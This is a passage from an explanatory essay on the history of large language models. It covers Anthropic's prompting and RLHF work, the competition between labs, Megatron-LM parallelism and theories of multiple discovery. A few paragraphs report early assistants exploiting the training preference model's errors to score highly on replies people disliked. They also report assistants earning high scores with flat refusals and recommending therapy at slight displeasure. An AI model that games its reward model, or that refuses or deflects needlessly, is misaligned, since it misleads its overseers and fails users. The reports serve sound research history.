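A plain language model continues a text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Anthropic's simplest remedy was to put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, before whatever the user wrote. In each, a person asks for help and an assistant replies politely and accurately, so the most likely continuation is another such reply. Kaplan and his colleague Catherine Olsson wrote the prompt without refining the wording much. The prompt was too long for GPT-3's context window.

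Askell and colleagues wanted the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote roughly 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and measured how often a model favoured the better one. The prompt raised the scores, and larger models gained more from it. None of the prompt's 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the prompted models often avoided causing harm. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones, and the prompt reduced this tendency.

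The prompt made the smaller models worse at writing computer programs, but it made the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters better. A lab that had tested only small models might have concluded that making a model behave well also makes it less capable.

A long prompt takes up space and requires extra computation every time someone uses the model. Anthropic therefore tried "context distillation", which trains a model to give the same probabilities without the prompt as it originally gave with it. This differs from training on the prompt's text. If the prompt is the list of numbers from 1 to 63, for example, the original model gives 64 a high probability of coming next, and distillation preserves that prediction. Training on the list only teaches the model that such lists are common, which doesn't make it likely to begin with 64. In chats, the distilled model did almost as well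 as the prompted one, which people preferred about 53% of the time.

### Learning from comparisons

Prompting has a limit, because the model may only imitate the kinds of behaviour it has already seen in text. Askell and colleagues therefore compared two ways of training a model to tell good answers from bad. In imitation learning, the model trains on good answers alone, with the usual next-token loss. A preference model learns from pairs. It gives each text a score, r, and for each pair the loss is

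log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)).

If the two texts receive equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.05 if the better text scores three points higher, and rises to 3.05 if the worse one does.

Preference models did much better than imitation on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as judging summaries, but only about as well on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, such as whether a program passes its tests. This makes sense because when quality varies by degrees, imitation must either discard all but the best examples or copy many mediocre ones, while a preference model can learn from every comparison.

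Human comparisons are expensive, so the team first trained its preference models on millions of comparisons taken from public websites. For example, a popular answer on the question site Stack Exchange counted as better than an unpopular one. The models then needed fewer human judgements to reach a given accuracy, even when the new task had little to do with the websites.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

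Four months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a preference model to train the assistant itself. All eight people in the table above were among the authors. The procedure had four steps:

1. Paid workers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model. At each turn it offered two replies, and the worker chose one.
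2. The team trained a preference model on these choices. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a person would choose reply A over reply B, 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). A lead of one point means 73%.
3. The assistant answered a large collection of prompts, and the preference model scored each answer. A reinforcement-learning program then adjusted the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring answers became more likely. It subtracted a small penalty for moving away from the original model.
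4. The workers chatted with the improved assistant, and the team used their new choices to train another preference model and another assistant. It did this roughly once a week for about five weeks.

In one task, the workers asked for help with anything they liked and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

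| What the workers chatted with | Choices about helpfulness | Choices about harm |
|---|---|---|
| A model distilled from the prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same kind of model, showing the best of several replies (usually 16) as ranked by a preference model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Assistants trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |

About 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic did not define "helpful" or "harmful" for them in any detail, and its own researchers agreed with their choices only about 63% of the time. For the third step, the team used 137,000 prompts from these conversations and 369,000 that a language model had written to imitate them.

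### What the training changed

Workers clearly preferred the trained assistants to the prompted model. They also preferred the final assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues warn that many of the questions were easy. As with prompting, the training made small models worse at standard tests and large ones better. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and did about as well as before when it contained several.

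Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflicted. A preference model trained only on choices about one did worse than chance at predicting choices about the other. Early assistants recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The team's method of collecting data contributed to this. Workers had picked the more harmful reply and continued from there, so the data showed what to avoid but seldom showed a good answer to a harmful request. A flat refusal was enough to earn a high score. The team reduced the problem by using more prompts about helpfulness.

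An assistant can also learn to write replies that the preference model scores highly but people don't like. To measure this, the team split its data in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used one to train the assistant and the other to check it. The two scores rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the preference model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the assistant was exploiting that model's errors. Larger preference models were harder to exploit. This problem was one reason for the weekly rounds, because the newest assistants produced the high-scoring replies on which the preference models most needed human judgements. In a test with equal amounts of data, workers preferred an assistant trained partly on data from these later rounds.

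### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic finished training a much more capable chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for TIME, that Amodei worried about what would follow if the company released it. Thompson dates the first internal version to August. *What is Anthropic’s Claude and what is it capable of?* says Anthropic was already considering a public release in the spring. That date may refer to an earlier assistant, such as the one in the April paper.

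Amodei later said on a podcast that Anthropic had feared a release would "kick off an arms race", and he called the decision not to release "very commercially expensive" (quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026). NDTV also reports his concern that a release might have pushed other companies to launch models without proper safety checks. This is a chief executive's flattering account of his own company, given years later. However, the April paper also supports the claim that Anthropic had a working assistant before ChatGPT, because it describes one in detail.

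OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic may have affected the date without releasing anything. According to four unnamed people cited by Inside Retail, OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately told staff to speed up a competing product, which came out two weeks later. Mallaby, in his biography of Hassabis, also writes that OpenAI hurried because of Anthropic, but he attributes this to a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its chatbot. The two accounts are compatible, since the chatbot existed but its release was not imminent.

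Two weeks is too short to develop an assistant from nothing. If these accounts are right, the news from Anthropic changed the timing of ChatGPT's release, but the technology came from work OpenAI had already done. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), published that December, used the April procedure to train the helpful assistants its experiments started from. Claude first became available to the public on 14 March 2023, according to Willison's blog (2026).

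### Four labs, two kinds of training

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all published trained assistants between January and September 2022.

| Assistant | Lab | Published | Parameters of largest model | How people judged replies | Main training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | January 2022 | 137 billion | Rated each reply separately | Fine-tuning on the ratings |
| InstructGPT | OpenAI | Early 2022 | 175 billion | Compared replies | Fine-tuning on written examples, then reinforcement learning |
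| Anthropic's assistant | Anthropic | April 2022 | 52 billion | Compared replies | Reinforcement learning |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | September 2022 | 70 billion | Compared replies and judged whether they broke rules | Reinforcement learning |

InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, using a method close to Anthropic's. Bai and colleagues list several differences. OpenAI first fine-tuned its model on good answers written by people, while Anthropic went almost straight to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's preference models had at most 6 billion parameters, compared with Anthropic's 52 billion. OpenAI also mixed ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning so that the model would not lose other skills, and did not train it specifically for harmlessness.

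DeepMind built Sparrow on Chinchilla. People compared Sparrow's replies and also tried to make it break particular rules, such as a rule against claiming to be human. DeepMind trained one model to predict people's preferences and another to predict rule-breaking, then used both in reinforcement learning. Sparrow could also search the web and show the user its evidence, as LaMDA could to some extent.

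Anthropic is unlikely to have copied InstructGPT from OpenAI's publication. Anthropic's April paper appeared only weeks after the full InstructGPT paper, and collecting the data alone must have taken longer than that. Anthropic had also said in December 2021 that it was studying preference models partly to use them for reinforcement learning. However, this overlap in timing does not establish that the two groups worked independently.

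### A common ancestor

OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all took the central idea from a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. The researchers showed people pairs of short video clips of a program playing a game or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. A model learned to predict the answers, and its predictions served as the reward for training the program. Askell and colleagues cite this paper for the loss formula used in their preference models.

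OpenAI researchers then applied the idea to language, first in the 2019 paper that Irving and Amodei co-wrote and again in 2020, when another team trained models to write better summaries. Bai and colleagues say their reinforcement learning follows the summary project's approach. The procedure was therefore public and had worked on a narrower task by the time Anthropic began.

The same people connect the three labs:

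- Amodei and Brown co-wrote the 2017 paper and then worked on GPT-3 before founding Anthropic.
- Jan Leike co-wrote the 2017 paper at DeepMind, then moved to OpenAI and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.
- Irving went from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he worked on Gopher and later on Sparrow.
- Askell is an author of both the InstructGPT paper, for work she did at OpenAI, and Anthropic's two papers.

Researchers at the labs also read one another's work before publication. Leike and Jeff Wu, who both co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, commented on a draft of Anthropic's December 2021 paper. Brown and colleagues thank Irving and Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper, for "early discussions of language model scaling". That acknowledgment is relevant to Gopher as well as Sparrow, because it confirms that Irving had discussed larger language models with the GPT-3 team before he started scaling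 them up at DeepMind.

The assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were therefore not a multiple discovery in Merton's sense. The case for LaMDA as an independent discovery is stronger, because Google's researchers were continuing their work on Meena and used neither comparisons nor reinforcement learning. They did, however, also draw on GPT-3.

Prompting is a smaller example of parallel work. DeepMind published its prompted version of Gopher in the same month as Anthropic's 14 conversations, and both labs had found that describing or demonstrating a helpful character could turn a plain model into an assistant. Neither lab is likely to have copied the other's paper, but both already knew from GPT-3 that a prompt could steer a large model, and asking for a helpful character was a small step from there.

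The evidence that several labs could each have produced an AI assistant is stronger than the evidence that they did so independently. By the summer of 2022, OpenAI had InstructGPT, Anthropic had Claude, Google had LaMDA and DeepMind was about to publish Sparrow. If OpenAI had decided against releasing ChatGPT, at least three other labs could have offered the public something similar. They were holding back out of caution or for commercial reasons, so the date of the first popular assistant depended much more on a company's decision than on any further discovery.

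## What the models shared and where they differed

The table compares GPT-3 with sixteen later models, in order of publication. It leaves out Meena, which came before GPT-3, and the much smaller CPM. The compute figures come from the 6ND formula, except LaMDA's, which comes from the number and speed of its chips. A dash marks an unknown value.

| Model and developer | Trained | Published | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Compute (10^23 FLOP) | Chips | Software | Staff from OpenAI | GPT-3's role in the paper |
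|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI | — | May 2020 | 175 | 300 | 3.15 | V100 | OpenAI's own | | |
| PanGu-α, Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei | Probably early 2021 | April 2021 | 207 | About 40 | 0.50 | Ascend 910 | MindSpore | — | Inspiration |
| HyperCLOVA, Naver (tested version) | October 2020 or later | May 2021 | 82 | 150 | 0.74 | A100 | Megatron-LM | — | Left a gap in sizes to study |
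| Jurassic-1, AI21 | 2021 | August 2021 | 178 | 300 | 3.20 | A100 | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | — | Inspiration |
| Yuan 1.0, Inspur | — | October 2021 | 246 | 180 | 2.65 | Graphics processors | — | — | "A milestone" |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, Microsoft and Nvidia | 2021 | October 2021 | 530 | 270 | 8.59 | A100 | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | Rewon Child | Example of few-shot learning |
| Gopher, DeepMind | November–December 2020 | December 2021 | 280 | 300 | 5.04 | TPUv3 | JAX, Haiku | Geoffrey Irving | Achieved the predicted gains |
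| GLaM, Google | — | December 2021 | 1,200 (97 per token) | 600 | 3.5 | TPUv4 | Google's own | — | Model to beat with less energy |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan, Baidu | Unfinished in December 2021 | December 2021 | 260 | — | — | V100, Ascend 910 | Baidu's PaddlePaddle | — | Showed what size can achieve |
| Anthropic's largest model | 2021 | December 2021 | 52 | 400 | 1.25 | — | — | Eight GPT-3 authors | "Substantially similar" training |
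| LaMDA, Google | By September 2021 | January 2022 | 137 | About 430 | 3.55 | TPUv3 | Google's own | — | One of two inspirations |
| Chinchilla, DeepMind | — | March 2022 | 70 | 1,400 | 5.88 | TPUv3, TPUv4 | JAX, Haiku | — | A source of the usual 300 billion tokens |
| PaLM, Google | — | April 2022 | 540 | 780 | 25.3 | TPUv4 | JAX, T5X, Pathways | Child, David Luan | First to show few-shot learning |
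| GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI | Finished January 2022 | April 2022 | 20 | 472 | 0.57 | A100 | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | — | Guide to settings |
| OPT-175B, Meta | November 2021–January 2022 | May 2022 | 175 | 300 | 3.15 | A100 | Megatron-LM, Meta's own | Susan Zhang | Model to replicate |
| BLOOM, BigScience | March–July 2022 | July 2022 | 176 | 366 | 3.87 | A100 | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | — | Example of few-shot learning |
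| GLM-130B, Tsinghua and Zhipu AI | May–July 2022 | August 2022 | 130 | 400 | 3.12 | A100 | — | — | Standard to match |

Published figures differ for some of these models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 325 billion tokens for Gopher, slightly more than DeepMind reports. It also lists 674 billion tokens and 5.54 × 10^23 FLOP for LaMDA, more than 50% above the table's figures. LaMDA's chips would have needed to run at 88% of their top speed to do that much computation in the 57.7 days Google reports, but Google measured 56.5%.

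All seventeen models are transformers, and all but two follow GPT-2 in predicting each token from the ones before it. The exceptions are ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which was trained on several tasks, and GLM-130B, which fills gaps in a text. All seventeen learned largely from web pages. But the labs trained them on at least four families of chips, and many labs collected their own text. Six of the models share a piece of software from Nvidia.

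### How Megatron-LM splits a layer

In September 2019, eight months before the GPT-3 paper, Nvidia released free code for training transformers too large for one chip. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) used ideas similar to those in Mesh-TensorFlow, an earlier Google system that needed its own language and compiler. Nvidia's version needed only a few extra operations in PyTorch, a popular free toolkit for neural networks.

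Most of a layer's parameters are in its feed-forward network. This multiplies the numbers for the tokens, X, by a matrix A, applies the function GeLU to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix, B:

Y = GeLU(XA), then Z = YB.

To use two chips, Megatron-LM cuts A down the middle into a left half, A₁, and a right half, A₂. It cuts B across the middle into a top half, B₁, and a bottom half, B₂. The calculation then goes as follows:

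1. Both chips receive all of X. The first computes Y₁ = GeLU(XA₁) and the second computes Y₂ = GeLU(XA₂).
2. Without exchanging anything, the first chip computes Y₁B₁ and the second Y₂B₂.
3. The chips add their results to get Z = Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂, and both keep the sum.

The direction of the first cut matters. If A were cut across the middle, each chip would have only part of each sum that goes into GeLU. Because GeLU(a + b) does not equal GeLU(a) + GeLU(b), the chips would have to exchange their partial sums before applying GeLU.

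Attention is easier to divide because a layer's attention heads work separately. Each chip takes some of the heads, and the chips add their results at the end. A layer therefore needs two exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. A network with 96 layers, like GPT-3, needs 384 exchanges for every batch of text. The exchanges take a lot of time unless the chips have very fast connections, so engineers usually split layers only among the eight chips of a single server.

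Shoeybi and colleagues tested the code by training a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 V100 processors. Together the processors performed 15.1 × 10^15 operations per second, 76% of what they would have achieved if each had run as fast as one working alone. At that speed, training GPT-3 would have taken 241 days. Nvidia had published a workable way to split large models before GPT-3 appeared, but had not yet used enough processors to train a model of GPT-3's size quickly.

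HyperCLOVA, Jurassic-1, Megatron-Turing NLG, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT and BLOOM all used Nvidia's Megatron-LM code. Nvidia later added an example script for a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and Zhang and colleagues took the settings for OPT's random starting parameters from that script. At DeepMind, Rae and colleagues used Megatron-LM's method to split Gopher's layers, and cited it, but wrote their own code with JAX and Haiku, toolkits from Google and DeepMind.

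OpenAI did not release GPT-3's training software, so these labs relied heavily on Nvidia's code to train large models. This supports overdetermination, because the code would have been available without GPT-3. It also means that the six projects did not each solve the engineering problem from scratch. Nvidia had a commercial reason to help them, since it sold the processors they ran the code on.

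### Megatron-Turing NLG

Microsoft and Nvidia also used their tools to build their own model, Megatron-Turing NLG, which they announced in October 2021 and described fully the following January. With 530 billion parameters, it was the largest dense model at the time. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, calculate that training needed 20 bytes of memory per parameter, or 10.6 terabytes in all, far more than the 80 gigabytes on an A100 processor.

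The team divided the work in the same three ways DeepMind had for Gopher. Megatron-LM split each layer among the eight processors of a server. Microsoft's DeepSpeed spread the 105 layers across a pipeline of 35 servers, three on each, so one copy of the model used 280 processors. DeepSpeed also ran several copies side by side.

A pipeline leaves some processors idle at the start and end of each update. If m passages go through p stages one at a time, the share of time the processors are busy is

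m / (m + p − 1).

With 2,240 processors there were eight copies of the model, and each handled 240 of the 1,920 passages in an update. The busy share was then 240/274, or 88%. With 3,360 processors, each copy had only 160 passages and the share fell to 82%. The speed per processor that the team measured also fell, from 126 trillion to 113 trillion operations per second. Even so, the larger set-up could have finished the training in about 35 days. The total compute was

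6 × 530 billion × 270 billion = 8.59 × 10^23 FLOP,

or 2.7 times GPT-3's.

Smith and colleagues relied on the GPT-3 paper for many of their choices. To set the learning rate, they plotted OpenAI's rates against model size and extended the trend. They gave their model the same number of worked examples in each test as OpenAI had, and filtered web pages with a similar classifier. Like several other labs, they used GPT-3's value of β2, which is lower than usual, and they reported that lowering it reduced spikes in the loss. Other teams could have discovered that benefit themselves, so the shared β2 value alone is weaker evidence of copying than the learning rate is.

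The Pile, EleutherAI's public collection, supplied about 62% of Megatron-Turing NLG's training text. Given several examples, the model scored 84.8% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, against 77.5% for GPT-3. On LAMBADA it scored 87.2%, less than one point higher than GPT-3. These are modest gains for a model with three times as many parameters, but its training run was very short for its size.

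Before GPT-3, Nvidia and Microsoft already thought bigger models were better. In 2019 Shoeybi and colleagues called larger language models "dramatically more useful", and Microsoft trained the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG before the GPT-3 paper came out. Mostofa Patwary, the second author of both the Megatron-LM and Megatron-Turing papers, had co-written Baidu's 2017 study of scaling. The two companies' largest dense model doubled in size in the five months before February 2020. At that pace they would have reached 530 billion parameters in early 2022, a few months later than they did. This suggests that GPT-3 may not have changed the companies' plans much, though two models are weak evidence for a trend.

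But both companies had ties to OpenAI. Microsoft provided the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, and Rewon Child worked on Megatron-Turing NLG at Nvidia between his work on GPT-3 and on Google's PaLM. Sharan Narang, who co-wrote the PaLM paper with Chowdhery and others, had also co-written the Baidu scaling study with Patwary. Researchers therefore carried the idea that scale improves performance from both Baidu and OpenAI to other companies.

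### Cottier's four routes

Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* described other groups as "working towards their own versions of GPT-3". That could mean copying GPT-3, improving on it or arriving at something similar alone. In his study for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier distinguishes four routes by which an AI capability can spread:

- **Open publication:** the developers make a model, dataset, program or idea available to everyone.
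- **Replication:** another group trains a model with the same architecture from scratch, and it scores within 2% of the original on the same tests.
- **Incremental research:** a group makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets a comparable or better result.
- **Multiple discovery:** two groups independently reach the same idea or result.

OpenAI never released GPT-3's parameters, so nobody obtained the model itself through open publication. Its recipe did spread that way, as did the Megatron-LM code and the Pile dataset. Meta built OPT by replicating GPT-3, then offered OPT's parameters to researchers. Cottier estimates that hundreds to thousands of them could download the model.

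OPT is the only replication in the table, and Cottier later had doubts about calling it one. GPT-NeoX-20B was an attempted replication that fell short. Cottier classes Gopher, HyperCLOVA, Jurassic-1, Megatron-Turing NLG, LaMDA, Yuan 1.0, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, Chinchilla and PaLM as incremental research. PanGu-α, GLaM, BLOOM and GLM-130B also belong in that category.

Some of these are borderline cases. Jurassic-1 matched GPT-3's ability more closely than OPT did, but it does not count as a replication because AI21 changed the network's shape and vocabulary. It is unclear whether PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0 Titan achieved a "comparable or better" result, since neither had been fully trained when its developers described it. Chinchilla was a modest change to Gopher, but the rule behind it was a new discovery.

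Cottier's definition of incremental research applies regardless of where a lab learned the method it changed. DeepMind, Google and the Microsoft–Nvidia partnership had all begun enlarging language models before the GPT-3 paper, so Gopher, LaMDA and Megatron-Turing NLG built partly on their developers' own work. A model can therefore be incremental research without being merely a response to OpenAI.

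People who had helped build GPT-3 took their knowledge to a new company, Anthropic, and built its model there. None of the four routes covers this, so movement of staff should count as a fifth. It also affected Gopher, Megatron-Turing NLG, PaLM and OPT.

Cottier doubts that multiple discovery played a significant part in the spread of GPT-3-like models, partly because he thinks other labs would have needed more time without OpenAI's papers. None of the models in the table is a clear counterexample. The best candidate for multiple discovery is still the early work on scaling laws, which produced a finding rather than a model.

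### Ranking the models by independence

A lab could be independent of OpenAI in how it made the finished model, in its recipe, in its belief that larger models would work better, or in its timing. For the finished model, the ranking below is based on whether the lab had its own data, chips and software. Chinchilla is left out because it was developed directly from Gopher.

| | Most independent | In between | Least independent |
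|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | PanGu-α, Gopher, GLaM, LaMDA, PaLM, ERNIE 3.0 Titan | HyperCLOVA, Yuan 1.0, GLM-130B, BLOOM, GPT-NeoX-20B, Megatron-Turing NLG, Anthropic's model | Jurassic-1, OPT |
| Recipe | ERNIE 3.0 Titan, GLM-130B, GLaM, LaMDA | Gopher, PaLM, Jurassic-1, BLOOM, GPT-NeoX-20B | PanGu-α, HyperCLOVA, Yuan 1.0, Megatron-Turing NLG, Anthropic's model, OPT |
| Belief in scale | LaMDA | Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG | The other eleven |
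| Timing | None | LaMDA, Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG | The other eleven |

A single model's independence can differ a lot from one level to another. PanGu-α, for example, is among the most independent as a finished model but among the least independent in its recipe. The labs in the table often did their own work on data and engineering, but they got the recipe and the belief in scale mostly from a few common sources.

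Even the labs with the most distinctive recipes borrowed something from OpenAI. ERNIE 3.0 Titan and GLM-130B, for example, have the same width as GPT-3. This borrowing shows that the labs knew OpenAI's work, but it may not have saved them much compute. Cottier estimates that knowing all the settings of a GPT-3-like model reduces the compute needed to replicate it by about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 20%. Most of these labs could have found their own settings.

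An independent belief in scale is much stronger evidence of multiple discovery. LaMDA ranks highest on this because Google had earlier results from Meena. Anthropic's founders had formed the belief at OpenAI, so they are not an independent source of it. No model ranks as fully independent on timing. Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia had relevant projects under way by May 2020, but all the models in the table came later, and their developers knew GPT-3 had worked.

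Cottier concludes that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power they needed, but had not realized how useful models like GPT-3 would be or how predictably they would improve with size. The second claim seems too strong for the researchers who built Meena or began the work that led to Gopher. It is more convincing for the people who decided how many chips those researchers could have.

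## What near-simultaneous results can and cannot prove

At least sixteen large language models followed GPT-3 within 27 months. Such a cluster may suggest that somebody would have built one around that time whatever OpenAI had done, and sociologists have reasoned this way about simultaneous discoveries for more than a century. The inference depends on how often such clusters occur by chance and how many of the results in them were independent.

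### From multiples to inevitability

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611, for example. Ogburn reasoned that an inventor mostly combines things that already exist, as the makers of the telegraph did with electricity, coils and batteries. Every generation also contains some very able people. He used the list as evidence that once the parts are available, several of these people can put them together, and if one fails another may succeed.

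Ogburn qualified the argument. He thought the steamboat was highly probable once people had boats and steam engines, but he was less sure about the wheel, which was probably invented only once. He also admitted that nobody could describe the conditions for an invention fully enough to explain why the aeroplane had not come ten years earlier.

Merton went further in 1961 and described singletons, rather than multiple discoveries, as "the residual cases, requiring special explanation" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He still had a place for genius. He thought other people would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many of them.

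Two years later Merton added that a discovery is inevitable only under certain conditions, which he called "still poorly identified" because historians know who solved a problem but seldom how many people tried and failed. He warned that if funders supported only one or two teams, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. His warning applies to large language models in 2020, when few organisations could have paid for a training run like GPT-3's.

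### Discoveries cut short by publication

Merton thought that every discovery was a potential multiple, and that many had only one discoverer because publication stopped others from making them too. In the words of the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton saw singletons as "merely forestalled multiples". His evidence included scientists' anxiety about priority, since people who fear being beaten must believe that somebody else could beat them. As a rule of thumb, he expected a biography that says a scientist cared little about priority to describe a fight over it a few pages later. But this is evidence of what scientists feared, and they may have overestimated their rivals.

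The hypothesis is hard to test because publication prevents the independent rediscovery that would confirm it. As Clancy notes, the people most capable of making a discovery independently are also likely to hear about it and turn to something else. Also, no case can count against the hypothesis if multiples confirm it and singletons are treated as discoveries that others would have made given more time. Merton himself called it "apparently incorrigible", according to *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014).

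Clancy describes some partial tests. In 2000 the US patent office began publishing most applications after 18 months instead of keeping them secret until it granted the patent. Lück and colleagues compared applicants from just before and just after the change. Earlier disclosure led to 5% to 15% fewer later applications that overlapped with pending ones. Publication therefore prevents some duplication, but most of the overlap continued.

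War provides another test of whether publication is what usually stops a second discovery. If it is, scientists who cannot read one another's work should often duplicate it. During the First World War, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that their subjects drifted further apart each year. In a similar case from the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a Soviet colleague gave him access to a body of work on such problems. These cases suggest that researchers cut off from each other often go in different directions. They are weaker evidence about the most important ideas, which may have crossed the border or occurred to people on both sides.

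Merton's explanation is less useful for language models than for most scientific discoveries. A mathematician gains little by proving a theorem again, but a company that wants to sell or control a language model needs its own even if a rival already has one. When OpenAI published its paper, other labs started projects instead of abandoning them. Publication may therefore hide multiples in mathematics or biology, but among language models it produced results that only look like multiples.

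### Apples picked at random

Some clusters would appear even if no discovery were inevitable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed this in 1963 with a simple model, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later developed the statistics. In the model, 1,000 people (the researchers) each pick one of 1,000 apples (the possible discoveries) at random, without seeing what the others do.

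| People who choose the apple | Expected number of apples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 368 |
| 1 | 368 |
| 2 | 184 |
| 3 | 61 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 4 |

These numbers follow the Poisson distribution. If each apple attracts μ people on average, the share of apples that attract exactly k people is

e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!,

and here μ is 1. About 26% of the apples are multiples, but any particular apple had a 37% chance of staying on the tree.

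The 632 apples that somebody picked stand for the discoveries historians can see, because nobody keeps a list of discoveries that people failed to make. Of these, 264 (42%) are multiples. Every one of the 632 could easily have been missed, but a historian might take such a high share of multiples as proof that each discovery was bound to happen.

In this model, an apple has a 99% chance of being picked only if it attracts 4.6 people on average. In an orchard full of such apples, only about 5% of those picked would have a single picker. So if discoveries were nearly certain, singletons should be rare unless something hides the other discoverers, which is why Merton needed his argument about publication.

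### How often multiples happen

Several studies that Clancy reviews measure how common multiples are in a whole population of projects, papers or patents, instead of starting from a list of famous cases. Each uses its own definition of a multiple.

| Study | What counts as a multiple | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom (1974) | A scientist reports that somebody else has already anticipated their current project | 1.2% of scientists, or about 2.5% over a whole project |
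| Hill and Stein (2020) | Separate teams work out the structures of closely related proteins | 2.9% of proteins |
| Painter and colleagues (2020) | More than one paper brings the same new technical word into evolutionary medicine in the same year | 5.6% of words (197 of 3,488) |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) | The US patent office has to decide which of two applicants invented something first | About 0.02% of patents |

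Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in 1966. Clancy doubles Hagstrom's 1.2% figure for the risk of being beaten to a result on a project, assuming that respondents were halfway through their projects on average. The risk adds up over a career, and 63% of respondents had been beaten at least once. Painter's figure is probably too high, because one author could have introduced the same word in two papers.

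Hill and Stein's study comes closest to answering Merton. Structural biologists usually submit a finished protein model to the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive that keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore find second teams that had finished their work before hearing of the first team's. But they could not count teams that heard the news early and gave up.

Under the apple model, a rate of 2.9% means that each structure attracts about 0.06 teams on average and that 94% of structures remain unsolved. A few multiples can therefore occur even when any given discovery is very unlikely. Clancy makes a similar point about time. If somebody drops an idea and the chance of another person publishing it is 2% to 3% a year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will publish it within 20 years.

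But averages can mislead, because some problems attract far more people than others. In the protein data, the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins with more than one discoverer also received more citations over five years than papers on proteins with only one (26 versus 17). Clancy concludes that ideas whose importance is obvious beforehand probably have many potential discoverers. An idea with a 10% annual chance of rediscovery has only a 12% chance of going 20 years without being found.

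GPT-3's importance was obvious to nearly everyone by 2022, but in 2019 many researchers expected little from larger models. Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are important ones that did not look important beforehand, because few people are trying to make them.

### A long tail

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched for multiples in a database of more than 40 million journal articles. They used the disruption index, which measures how far a paper replaces the earlier work it builds on:

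D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k).

N_i is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, N_j the number that cite both, and N_k the number that cite only the references. If these are 60, 10 and 30, D is (60 − 10)/100, or 0.5. Li and colleagues argue that a high D mainly means that a paper has displaced its most-cited reference.

They selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and counted them as multiples if they had displaced the same reference. For example, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 both reformulated Kurt Gödel's results of 1931. Very large groups of papers were much more common than in the Poisson distribution that chance would produce if every discovery were equally attractive. The same pattern appeared in Merton's 264 cases, Simonton's 1,434 and 880 from the Protein Data Bank.

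Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, although funding and infrastructure affect how and when they happen. Their data do not establish inevitability, because they began with successful papers and so their sample contains no discoveries that nobody made. The long tail in their distribution shows that a few problems are very crowded, but hardly anyone works on the problems at the other end.

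Their method also cannot show whether two groups worked independently. They count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, though Watson and Crick had used Franklin's X-ray results. Under this definition, two language-model papers could be a multiple even if one team had read the other's work before starting.

The index can also miss multiples. If two teams make the same discovery and the second cites the first, later papers will often cite both. Each paper that does so counts towards N_j in the second team's score, as if the second team had only extended the first team's work. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes this fault and adds that a single missing citation can move a score from −1 to 1.

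### When two discoveries are the same

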